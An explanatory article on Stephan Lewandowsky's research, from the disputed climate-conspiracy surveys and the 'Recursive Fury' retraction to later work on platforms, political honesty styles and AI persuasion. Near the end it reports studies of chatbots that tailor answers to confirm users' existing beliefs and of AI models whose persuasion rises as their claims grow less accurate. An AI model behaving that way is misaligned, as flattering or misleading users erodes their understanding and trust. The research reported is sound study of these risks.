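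The reply is convincing on measurement error and on changing the sample after the fact, but less so on the shape of the relationship, because a linear model can correct for error and still miss a curved relationship. The two sides agreed that the effect was small. Lewandowsky put it at about 4% of the variation in views on climate, compared with more than 60% for free-market views. He added that small effects can matter across a whole population, citing lead exposure and children's IQ.

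Later research has narrowed the claim further. In 2018 Matthew Hornsey, Emily Harris and Kelly Fielding compared 25 countries and found that conspiracy beliefs and conservative ideology were more consistently linked to climate scepticism in the United States than elsewhere. In most countries the links were weak. Some people also believe the opposite conspiracy theory, that a plot is hiding how bad climate change is. *Denialist vs. warmist climate change conspiracy beliefs* found only a small and unstable link between this belief and denialist conspiracy beliefs in ordinary adult samples. A general tendency to believe conspiracy theories may therefore lead to climate denial mainly in people whose politics already incline them towards it.

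### "Recursive Fury"

While critics examined the 2012 data, two of Lewandowsky's collaborators, John Cook and Michael Marriott, searched the web daily from August to October 2012 for the critics' theories about the paper and its authors. Cook and Marriott ran a blog critical of climate sceptics. With Lewandowsky and Oberauer, they published the results in *Frontiers in Psychology* in March 2013 as "Recursive fury". The title refers to people responding to a paper about conspiracy theories with what the four regarded as more conspiracy theories.

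One of their examples concerned the five sceptical blogs that had not posted the survey link. Bloggers suspected that the researchers had never contacted any sceptical blogs, and 25 said they had not been approached, though five of them had received an invitation. When Lewandowsky named the five, bloggers became suspicious of other things, such as why those five had been invited later than other blogs.

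The paper sorted such theories by features of conspiracist thinking, among them "nefarious intent", "nihilistic skepticism" and "persecuted victim". The researchers deliberately classified theories regardless of whether they were true. That avoided an argument over every accusation, but a fair criticism could be listed if people voiced it suspiciously enough. The list included the possibility of fake answers, which Curtis had also raised. A table in the original paper also identified several bloggers, including McIntyre, as the first to propose particular theories.

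The journal and the University of Western Australia (UWA), where Lewandowsky then worked, received complaints. In Climate Audit's *Lewandowsky's Fury* (2014), McIntyre says he complained of false and defamatory statements about himself. He also disputed that Skeptical Science had carried the survey link, and said Curtis had confirmed that it had not. UWA investigated and cleared Lewandowsky of misconduct. McIntyre thought the inquiry was suspiciously quick, because some complaints dated from April 2013 and the university had reported its verdict by early May.

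The journal had taken the paper off its website within weeks of publication. *Revisiting a Retraction*, on Shaping Tomorrow's World, gives Lewandowsky's account of the next year. In June 2013 the journal's representatives told him that they saw no academic or ethical grounds for retraction but were worried about defamation. In August they decided that the risk under English libel law was too great, and invited a replacement. He and his co-authors submitted one on 1 January 2014, having paraphrased quotations until a Google search no longer found the originals. The journal rejected it in February.

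The formal notice, Frontiers in Psychology's *Retraction* (2014), appeared in March. It stated that the journal had found no academic or ethical fault in the study but had retracted it because the legal context was "insufficiently clear". Lawyers for both sides had negotiated the wording. UWA then hosted the paper on its own website, and the university's chief lawyer said he was comfortable with the legal risk. Three editors of Frontiers journals resigned, according to Retraction Watch's *[W]e did not succeed* (2014).

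On 4 April the publisher gave a different reason. Zucca and Fenter (2014), in *Retraction of Recursive Fury*, wrote that the paper did not sufficiently protect the rights of the people studied, because it described identifiable individuals in terms of "psychopathological characteristics". They called some of the complaints "well argued and cogent", denied receiving any threats, and said the replacement paper was too similar to the original.

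A week later the publisher's editor-in-chief, Markram (2014), made the ethical case more fully in *Rights of Human Subjects in Scientific Papers*, arguing that people who post in public have not consented to "a public psychological diagnosis". He asked readers to imagine scientists using machine learning to assign personality traits to people from their public statements, and then publishing their names.

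Gizmodo's *This is my favorite new bizarro science scandal* quotes a critic who saw an extraordinary conflict of interest, since Lewandowsky was studying public criticism of his own competence. A reader responding to Brembs's *If you comment online you're on stage* (2014) argued that Lewandowsky and his coauthors had provoked some of the comments by arguing with the bloggers, and that this made the bloggers research participants with a right not to be named.

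Lewandowsky objected that the new reason contradicted the notice both sides had signed. In Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Clarifying a revisited retraction*, he wrote that the journal had discussed only defamation for a year, and asked why it had turned down an anonymised version if it was worried about identification. He added that at least one complainant had publicly claimed to have threatened the journal. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Keeping it real* (2014) also noted that the publisher had changed its position, and called the term "human subjects" perhaps disingenuous for an analysis of blog posts. A panel the journal had appointed found that most experts, though not all, regarded blog posts as public data, according to its report as quoted by a reader of Retraction Watch's *Recursive recursiveness* (2015).

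The publisher handled the case badly. Its April statements are hard to reconcile with the notice it had agreed to weeks earlier, which Lewandowsky was entitled to rely on. Markram's principle is still sound. The researchers could have studied the theories without naming anyone, as they later showed, and they should have been more cautious than usual because they were part of the dispute.

The *Journal of Social and Political Psychology* published the anonymised study in July 2015 as "Recurrent Fury", with Scott Brophy and Elisabeth Lloyd as additional authors. The paper added two experiments with people who knew nothing of the dispute. In one, described in Columbia Law School's *Studies Link Rejection of Established Climate Science with Conspiracist Ideation* (2015), participants rated comments from the blogs and critical comments by PhD students. They judged the blog comments to be conspiracist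 and the students' comments to be scientific criticism.

This counters the suspicion that only the offended authors could see conspiracism in the comments. But Lewandowsky and colleagues had chosen which blog comments to study, so the ratings can't show how common such thinking was among their critics. They claimed only an "existence proof" that conspiratorial discussion occurred on these blogs, and they wrote that Dixon and Jones's published critique had no conspiratorial features.

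### Telling people that scientists agree

The blog survey had also asked people to estimate how many scientists out of 100 accept that human emissions cause climate change, that HIV causes AIDS and that smoking causes lung cancer. Those who perceived more agreement were more likely to accept the science (a correlation of 0.43), but the survey could not show which belief came first. Lewandowsky, Gilles Gignac and Samuel Vaughan tested this in a small experiment, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2013. They told some participants that 97 out of 100 climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming, and those participants attributed more of the warming to human emissions than a control group did. According to Lewandowsky and colleagues, the message worked especially well on people whose politics inclined them to reject the science.

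In 2016 Cook and Lewandowsky found that last result again in Australia but not in the United States, where the strongest supporters of free markets became less accepting of climate change after reading about the consensus. Other researchers have mostly found small gains in acceptance and little sign that the message backfires. In 2024 Bojana Večkalov and colleagues tested it on more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. The message corrected their estimates of scientific agreement and slightly raised belief in climate change and worry about it, but did not increase support for public action.

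*Gender and ideological orientation moderate the influence of climate misinformation* reports a 2025 experiment in which people who read a text on the consensus were slightly less sceptical than people who read a text denying climate change. The difference was a fifth of a standard deviation, and it would probably have been even smaller if the comparison had been with a neutral text.

The most demanding comparison is a megastudy, a single large experiment that tests many messages against the same control group. Jan Voelkel, Robb Willer and colleagues published theirs in *Nature Climate Change* in 2026 as a registered report, which means the journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. They tested the ten most-cited climate messages on more than 13,000 Americans. Six of the ten changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. That is a realistic range to expect from a short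 climate message, and well below what the 2013 experiment had led people to hope for. A consensus message is still worth using because it is true, cheap and easy to repeat.

Scientists agree on the cause of global warming but are unsure how severe it will be. Lewandowsky, James Risbey and colleagues argued in 2014 that this uncertainty, which opponents of climate policy often cite to justify waiting, is a reason to act, because damage grows faster than temperature. If damage rose with the square of warming, warming that was certain to reach 3°C would cause 9 units of damage, while an even chance of 2°C or 4°C would cause 10 on average.

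## What does he now say about technology, AI and democracy?

Lewandowsky's climate research mostly examined why individuals reject good evidence. Since about 2020 he has paid more attention to the companies that choose what people see online. Social media platforms earn money by holding people's attention and selling it to advertisers, a business model known as the attention economy. People are drawn to information that is negative, emotional or about conflict, so software that picks posts to keep them scrolling will show them plenty of it, whether or not it is true. In *Fractured Reality*, Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2026) conclude that this model favours content that threatens democracy, though nobody designed it to.

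They worry more about the loss of shared facts than about any single false belief. Two parties can bargain over immigration if they roughly agree on how many people are arriving. If each has its own figures, evidence can't settle their disputes, and voters can't hold a government accountable for its record.

It is less clear how much of this the platforms cause. In one experiment on X, researchers moved posts that were hostile to the other party or to democracy further down people's feeds. Participants' dislike of the other side fell by about as much as it had risen among Americans in three years. An earlier experiment replaced Facebook's algorithm with a chronological feed and found no such change. Scharfbillig and colleagues object that Facebook had also altered the comparison group's feed to reduce misinformation before the 2020 election. That is a fair reason to discount the result, but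 it doesn't make the result evidence for their view. Citing data on 208 million Facebook users, they also attribute about a third of the political segregation in news to the algorithm and two thirds to people's own choices.

### Fact-speaking and belief-speaking

His European project PRODEMINFO started from the idea that a politician's supporters may care more about authenticity than accuracy. *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* (Huttunen and Lewandowsky, 2026) describes two ideas of honesty. Fact-speaking means keeping to accurate claims and pointing to evidence, while belief-speaking means sincerely saying what one thinks and feels, without reference to evidence. A mayor can fact-speak by quoting police figures on burglary, or belief-speak by saying the streets no longer feel safe, without lying in either case.

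Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2023), in *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts*, looked for both styles in tweets by members of the US Congress from 2011 to 2022. Both became more common in both parties, particularly from late 2016. Republicans who did more belief-speaking also shared lower-quality sources, but the researchers found little or no such link among Democrats.

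Carrella, Aroyehun and colleagues (2025) found that public replies to US politicians' tweets tend to match the style of the original tweet, and they reproduced the effect in an experiment (*Different honesty conceptions align across US politicians' tweets and public replies*). The team adds in its own account, *When Congress moves from evidence to intuition*, that the match held even when the same citizen replied to the same politician on separate occasions, so politicians probably don't just attract followers who already talk the way they do.

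Huttunen and Lewandowsky tested whether people's idea of honesty affects what they will tolerate from politicians. In four experiments, 1,537 people in Britain and the United States adopted the view of either "Sam", who valued sincerity, or "Taylor", who valued accuracy. They then read about a fictional politician and judged how acceptable it is for politicians to be dishonest, incite violence or expand their own power. Those who took Sam's view were more tolerant. In the last experiment, taking Taylor's view rather than Sam's lowered tolerance by 0.63 points on a seven-point scale among people on the left, and by 0.35 among people on the right.

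One weakness of the design is that the fictional politician always matched the assigned view of honesty. People in Sam's role read about a man who speaks his mind, and people in Taylor's role read about one who sticks to verifiable facts. Part of the difference may come from the politician's style rather than the reader's idea of honesty. Participants also played their roles for just a few minutes, and the researchers don't claim to have changed anyone's lasting beliefs.

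### A century and a half of speeches in Congress

In *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches* (2025), Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues applied a similar distinction to a much longer record. They collected 14 million speeches from 1879 to 2022 and kept 8.4 million after removing procedural speeches, duplicates and fragments.

They also drew up two lists of words. The evidence list has 49, such as "fact", "data" and "proof", and the intuition list has 35, such as "guess", "believe" and "common sense". Counting these words alone would miss speeches that make the same point in other terms. The team therefore used Word2Vec, a program that represents each word as 300 numbers, learned from the words that appear around it. Words that speakers use in similar contexts get similar numbers. Averaging the numbers for each list gives one profile for evidence and one for intuition, and averaging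 the words of a passage gives a profile for the passage. The program then measures how closely the passage resembles each list, corrects for length, and expresses both results in standard deviations from the average (z):

score = z(similarity to evidence words) − z(similarity to intuition words)

A passage that is 0.5 standard deviations above average on evidence and 0.2 below average on intuition scores 0.7. The score measures the style of an argument, so a speech full of false statistics could score highly.

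The team checked the method by having 156 people rate 592 passages. When a passage rated evidence-based was paired with one rated intuition-based, the score ranked the evidence-based one higher 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was about 60% for three of the early decades, so the dip the team reports around 1900 is uncertain. From 1969 on, it ranged from 74% to 94%.

The average score rose from the 1940s, peaked at 0.36 in 1975-76 and then fell by about 0.03 per two-year session to the lowest level on record. Both parties' scores followed a similar path, although Republicans' scores dropped further in 2021-22. The decline remained when the team weighted all topics equally and when it accounted for changes in word meanings.

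As evidence-based language declined, the parties' voting records moved apart. The correlation between the language score and polarization is −0.62. In the preprint, Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2024) called polarization "an immediate driver" of politicians' rhetoric. In the published version, they said only that the two evolve in tandem and that there is no causal evidence.

The more cautious wording is right. Polarization in one session helped predict the language of the next, but not the reverse, and adding polarization to the model raised the share of variation it explained only from 86% to 87%. Other factors could have changed both the language and the voting. Television cameras, which arrived in the House in 1979 and the Senate in 1986, gave members a reason to perform for viewers, and party leaders control who speaks. The score's correlation with income inequality in the following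 session is much stronger, at −0.95, but this too compares two trends that moved slowly and changed direction once, and such trends often match by chance.

The word lists may also create part of the link with polarization. The intuition list includes "lie", "dishonest", "phony", "propaganda" and "fake news", so a senator who accuses an opponent of lying moves the score towards intuition. A more hostile Congress will contain more such accusations, whatever its members think about evidence. The team's examples of low-scoring speeches include a tribute to a dead colleague.

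### Can AI target voters by personality?

Microtargeting means fitting a political message to the traits of the person who will see it. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to have swayed voters this way in 2016, though it probably exaggerated greatly. Generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, can write a version for every type of person in seconds, a task that used to take a lot of work.

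Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested the idea with openness to experience, a personality trait. People high in openness seek novelty, and people low in it prefer the familiar. The researchers took ten real political advertisements from Facebook and used a language model to estimate how much each would appeal to open people. They then calculated the mismatch between every person and every ad:

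mismatch = |z(person's openness) − z(ad's openness)|

If a person scores one standard deviation above average and the ad scores one below, the mismatch is 2. British participants rated how persuasive each ad was, from 1 to 5. Each extra unit of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 points in the first study (440 people) and 0.08 in the second (804).

For two further studies, AI models rewrote each ad in two versions, one for open people and one for less open people. The drop was 0.03 points per unit with ChatGPT and 0.01 with the older GPT-3, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. Much stronger models have since replaced these two, which were the ones available in early 2023.

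The three researchers used a simulation to estimate that a better match in style would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000, and pointed out that elections are often decided by smaller margins. But they counted people as persuaded once their rating of an ad passed the middle of the scale, and many people can find an ad persuasive and still vote as they always have.

*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested warnings as a remedy for microtargeting. Participants saw real Facebook ads, some matched to their personality. On half of the matched ads, a popup warned participants that the style seemed tailored to appeal to them. The table gives the average persuasiveness ratings.

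| | Study 1 (666 people) | Study 2a (432) | Study 2b (669) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads that did not match | 2.47 | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Matched ads with a warning | 2.66 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| Matched ads without a warning | 2.68 | 2.74 | 2.84 |

The warning made a statistically significant difference only in the third study, and Carrella and colleagues dismissed even that as too small to matter. But they treated any effect within 0.126 points of zero as negligible, a generous threshold when the whole advantage of matching was only 0.15 to 0.22 points. In the third study, the warning removed more than a third of that advantage. The paper's title is accurate, since warnings did not eliminate the advantage, but the studies don't establish that warnings are useless. Participants also knew that the matching relied on their answers to earlier surveys, which may have bothered them less than covert profiling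 would. Whether warnings work matters for policy because the EU's AI Act relies heavily on transparency.

Researchers who measured changes in political attitudes, rather than ratings of the message, have found little benefit from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages using personal details about each participant. The messages were persuasive, but no more so than generic ones. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with critics that these results don't prove personalization can't work. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports attitude shifts of 2.5 to 4 percentage points in most conditions, with no sign that tailored messages or a conversation with the AI were more persuasive than a single generic message.

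Two much larger studies appeared in December 2025. In *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported on 19 AI models that discussed 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training and instructing the models to persuade increased their persuasiveness far more than personalizing their messages did. These methods worked by getting the models to make more factual claims, but they also made the claims less accurate. In *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues described chatbots that argued for candidates before national elections. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and opposition voters in Canada and Poland shifted by about 10 points. Those are large effects for a political message, but the participants had agreed to talk politics with a chatbot, which most voters may never do.

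Lewandowsky was right that AI could persuade people cheaply and on a large scale. The evidence now suggests that the main danger comes from AI making many plausible claims, some of them false, and much less from matching a message to someone's personality.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

Personalization may matter in another way if people return to the same chatbot for months, and two of PRODEMINFO's 2025 papers deal with this. *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking* concerns people who put their existing beliefs into a health question and get an answer that supports those beliefs. *The governance & behavioral challenges of generative artificial intelligence's hypercustomization capabilities* examines AI that adapts its answers to each user's stated and unstated preferences.

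In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) combine the two ideas. They suggest that user and chatbot gradually adapt to each other, so that the user asks narrower questions and grows more confident without learning anything new. To counter this, they recommend habits such as deciding beforehand whether the chatbot is a tool or an adviser, asking it for the strongest counterargument, and checking one independent source before acting. The paper offers a framework but no experiment, so neither the drift nor the remedies have much direct support yet.

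### Two reports for the European Commission

Lewandowsky has put his broader case to policy makers in two reports for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Technology and Democracy* (2020) identified four pressure points: the attention economy, menus and default settings that steer users, the algorithms that select content, and misinformation. Its proposals included a ban on microtargeted political advertising and rules requiring platforms to explain how their algorithms use personal data.

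*Fractured Reality*, which he led jointly with the Commission's Mario Scharfbillig, appeared in April 2026. It keeps the four pressure points but puts more emphasis on who owns the platforms and how they make money. He and his colleagues argue that much disinformation now aims to distract people and make them distrust everything, rather than to convince them of a particular lie. They describe a "fantasy-industrial complex", in which politicians, influencers, platforms and audiences jointly produce versions of reality without anyone coordinating them. They conclude that misinformation is a symptom and that fighting it alone is not enough.

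They recommend taxing digital advertising to encourage other business models, letting users choose among algorithms from competing providers, and stopping people who spread clearly identified misinformation from earning advertising income. They also want public money for European platforms and cloud services, and a "CERN for Data and Democracy", a shared research centre modelled on Europe's physics laboratory.

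On AI, they found only limited evidence that it had changed the course of recent elections. They are more concerned that its fluent answers give people an illusion of knowledge. Their statement that language models never say "I don't know" is too sweeping, because current chatbots sometimes do, and many also look up sources.

The report applies a standard of "minimum viable evidence", under which governments begin testing remedies before researchers have firmly established the harm. That is sensible for a trial that a platform can switch off, but it is a weaker basis for a new tax or continent-wide infrastructure, which would be hard to undo.

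The British Academy credits the 2020 report with shaping EU law, but the evidence for this is thin. The law did move in the same direction. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, makes the largest ones assess and reduce risks such as the spread of disinformation, and a 2024 regulation restricts the targeting of political ads. But the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, about seven weeks after the report came out, when most of the drafting must have been finished. The report could have influenced the later negotiations, during which Lewandowsky held his fellowship at the Joint Research Centre. However, many regulators, campaigners and members of the European Parliament wanted similar rules, so the report was probably one influence among many.

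*Fractured reality* (2026), the Joint Research Centre's summary of the second report, links that report to the European Democracy Shield, the Commission's programme against foreign manipulation and disinformation. It is too early to tell whether any law will follow.

### Is the alarm justified?

Some researchers think the danger is exaggerated, including the psychologist Sacha Altay, a co-author of *Fractured Reality*. In 2023 Altay, Manon Berriche and Alberto Acerbi argued that people see much less misinformation than headlines imply, and that clicking on a false story doesn't mean believing it. The same year, Felix Simon, Altay and Hugo Mercier called fears about generative AI overblown. They argued that people who want false stories can already find more than they could ever read, so a larger supply will change little. Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues similarly argued in *Nature*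 in June 2024 that most people rarely encounter false and inflammatory content, and that a small fringe actively seeks it out.

Ullrich Ecker, Lewandowsky and five others made the opposing case in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, published in *Nature* that month. They pointed out that some claims, such as that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election, are plainly false and have consequences. They also defended misinformation researchers against the charge of acting as unelected judges of truth.

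Even when average exposure to misinformation is low, a small group of believers can do serious damage, as the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 showed. The sceptics' argument about AI is stronger for written stories that people must seek out than for chatbots, which people consult for other reasons and which can change minds in conversation.

Much of the disagreement comes from how people define misinformation. Scharfbillig and colleagues estimate that it makes up 1% to 10% of the news and civic content people see online, and 10% to 30% on contentious topics such as climate and health. They also cite a study's estimate that accurate but misleading Facebook posts about vaccines did 46 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as posts that fact-checkers had marked false. Someone who counts only provable falsehoods will therefore find a much smaller problem than someone who also counts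 misleading truths.

The broader definition strengthens the free-speech objection, because if true statements can also count as misinformation, whoever applies the label has even more discretion. Critics fear that governments and platforms will use the label to suppress opinions they dislike, or claims that later turn out to be reasonable. For example, in 2021 Facebook removed posts saying that COVID-19 was man-made, then reversed the policy within months.

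In a 2023 experiment with 2,564 Americans, Anastasia Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and colleagues found that most participants would remove harmful falsehoods, such as Holocaust denial, although Republicans were less willing than Democrats. Platforms can learn from this what the public will accept, but majority support doesn't answer the free-speech objection, because speech protections exist largely for people whom the majority would silence. Lewandowsky returned to the subject in *Science* in 2025 with *Free speech, fact checking, and the right to accurate information*.

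*Fractured Reality* relies less on deleting posts than on changing how platforms work, which avoids part of the problem. But someone would still have to decide whose advertising income to cut off and which posts are antidemocratic enough for an algorithm to rank lower. Nobody would have to make such decisions to tax all advertising or let users choose their algorithms, so those proposals are the easiest to defend against accusations of censorship.
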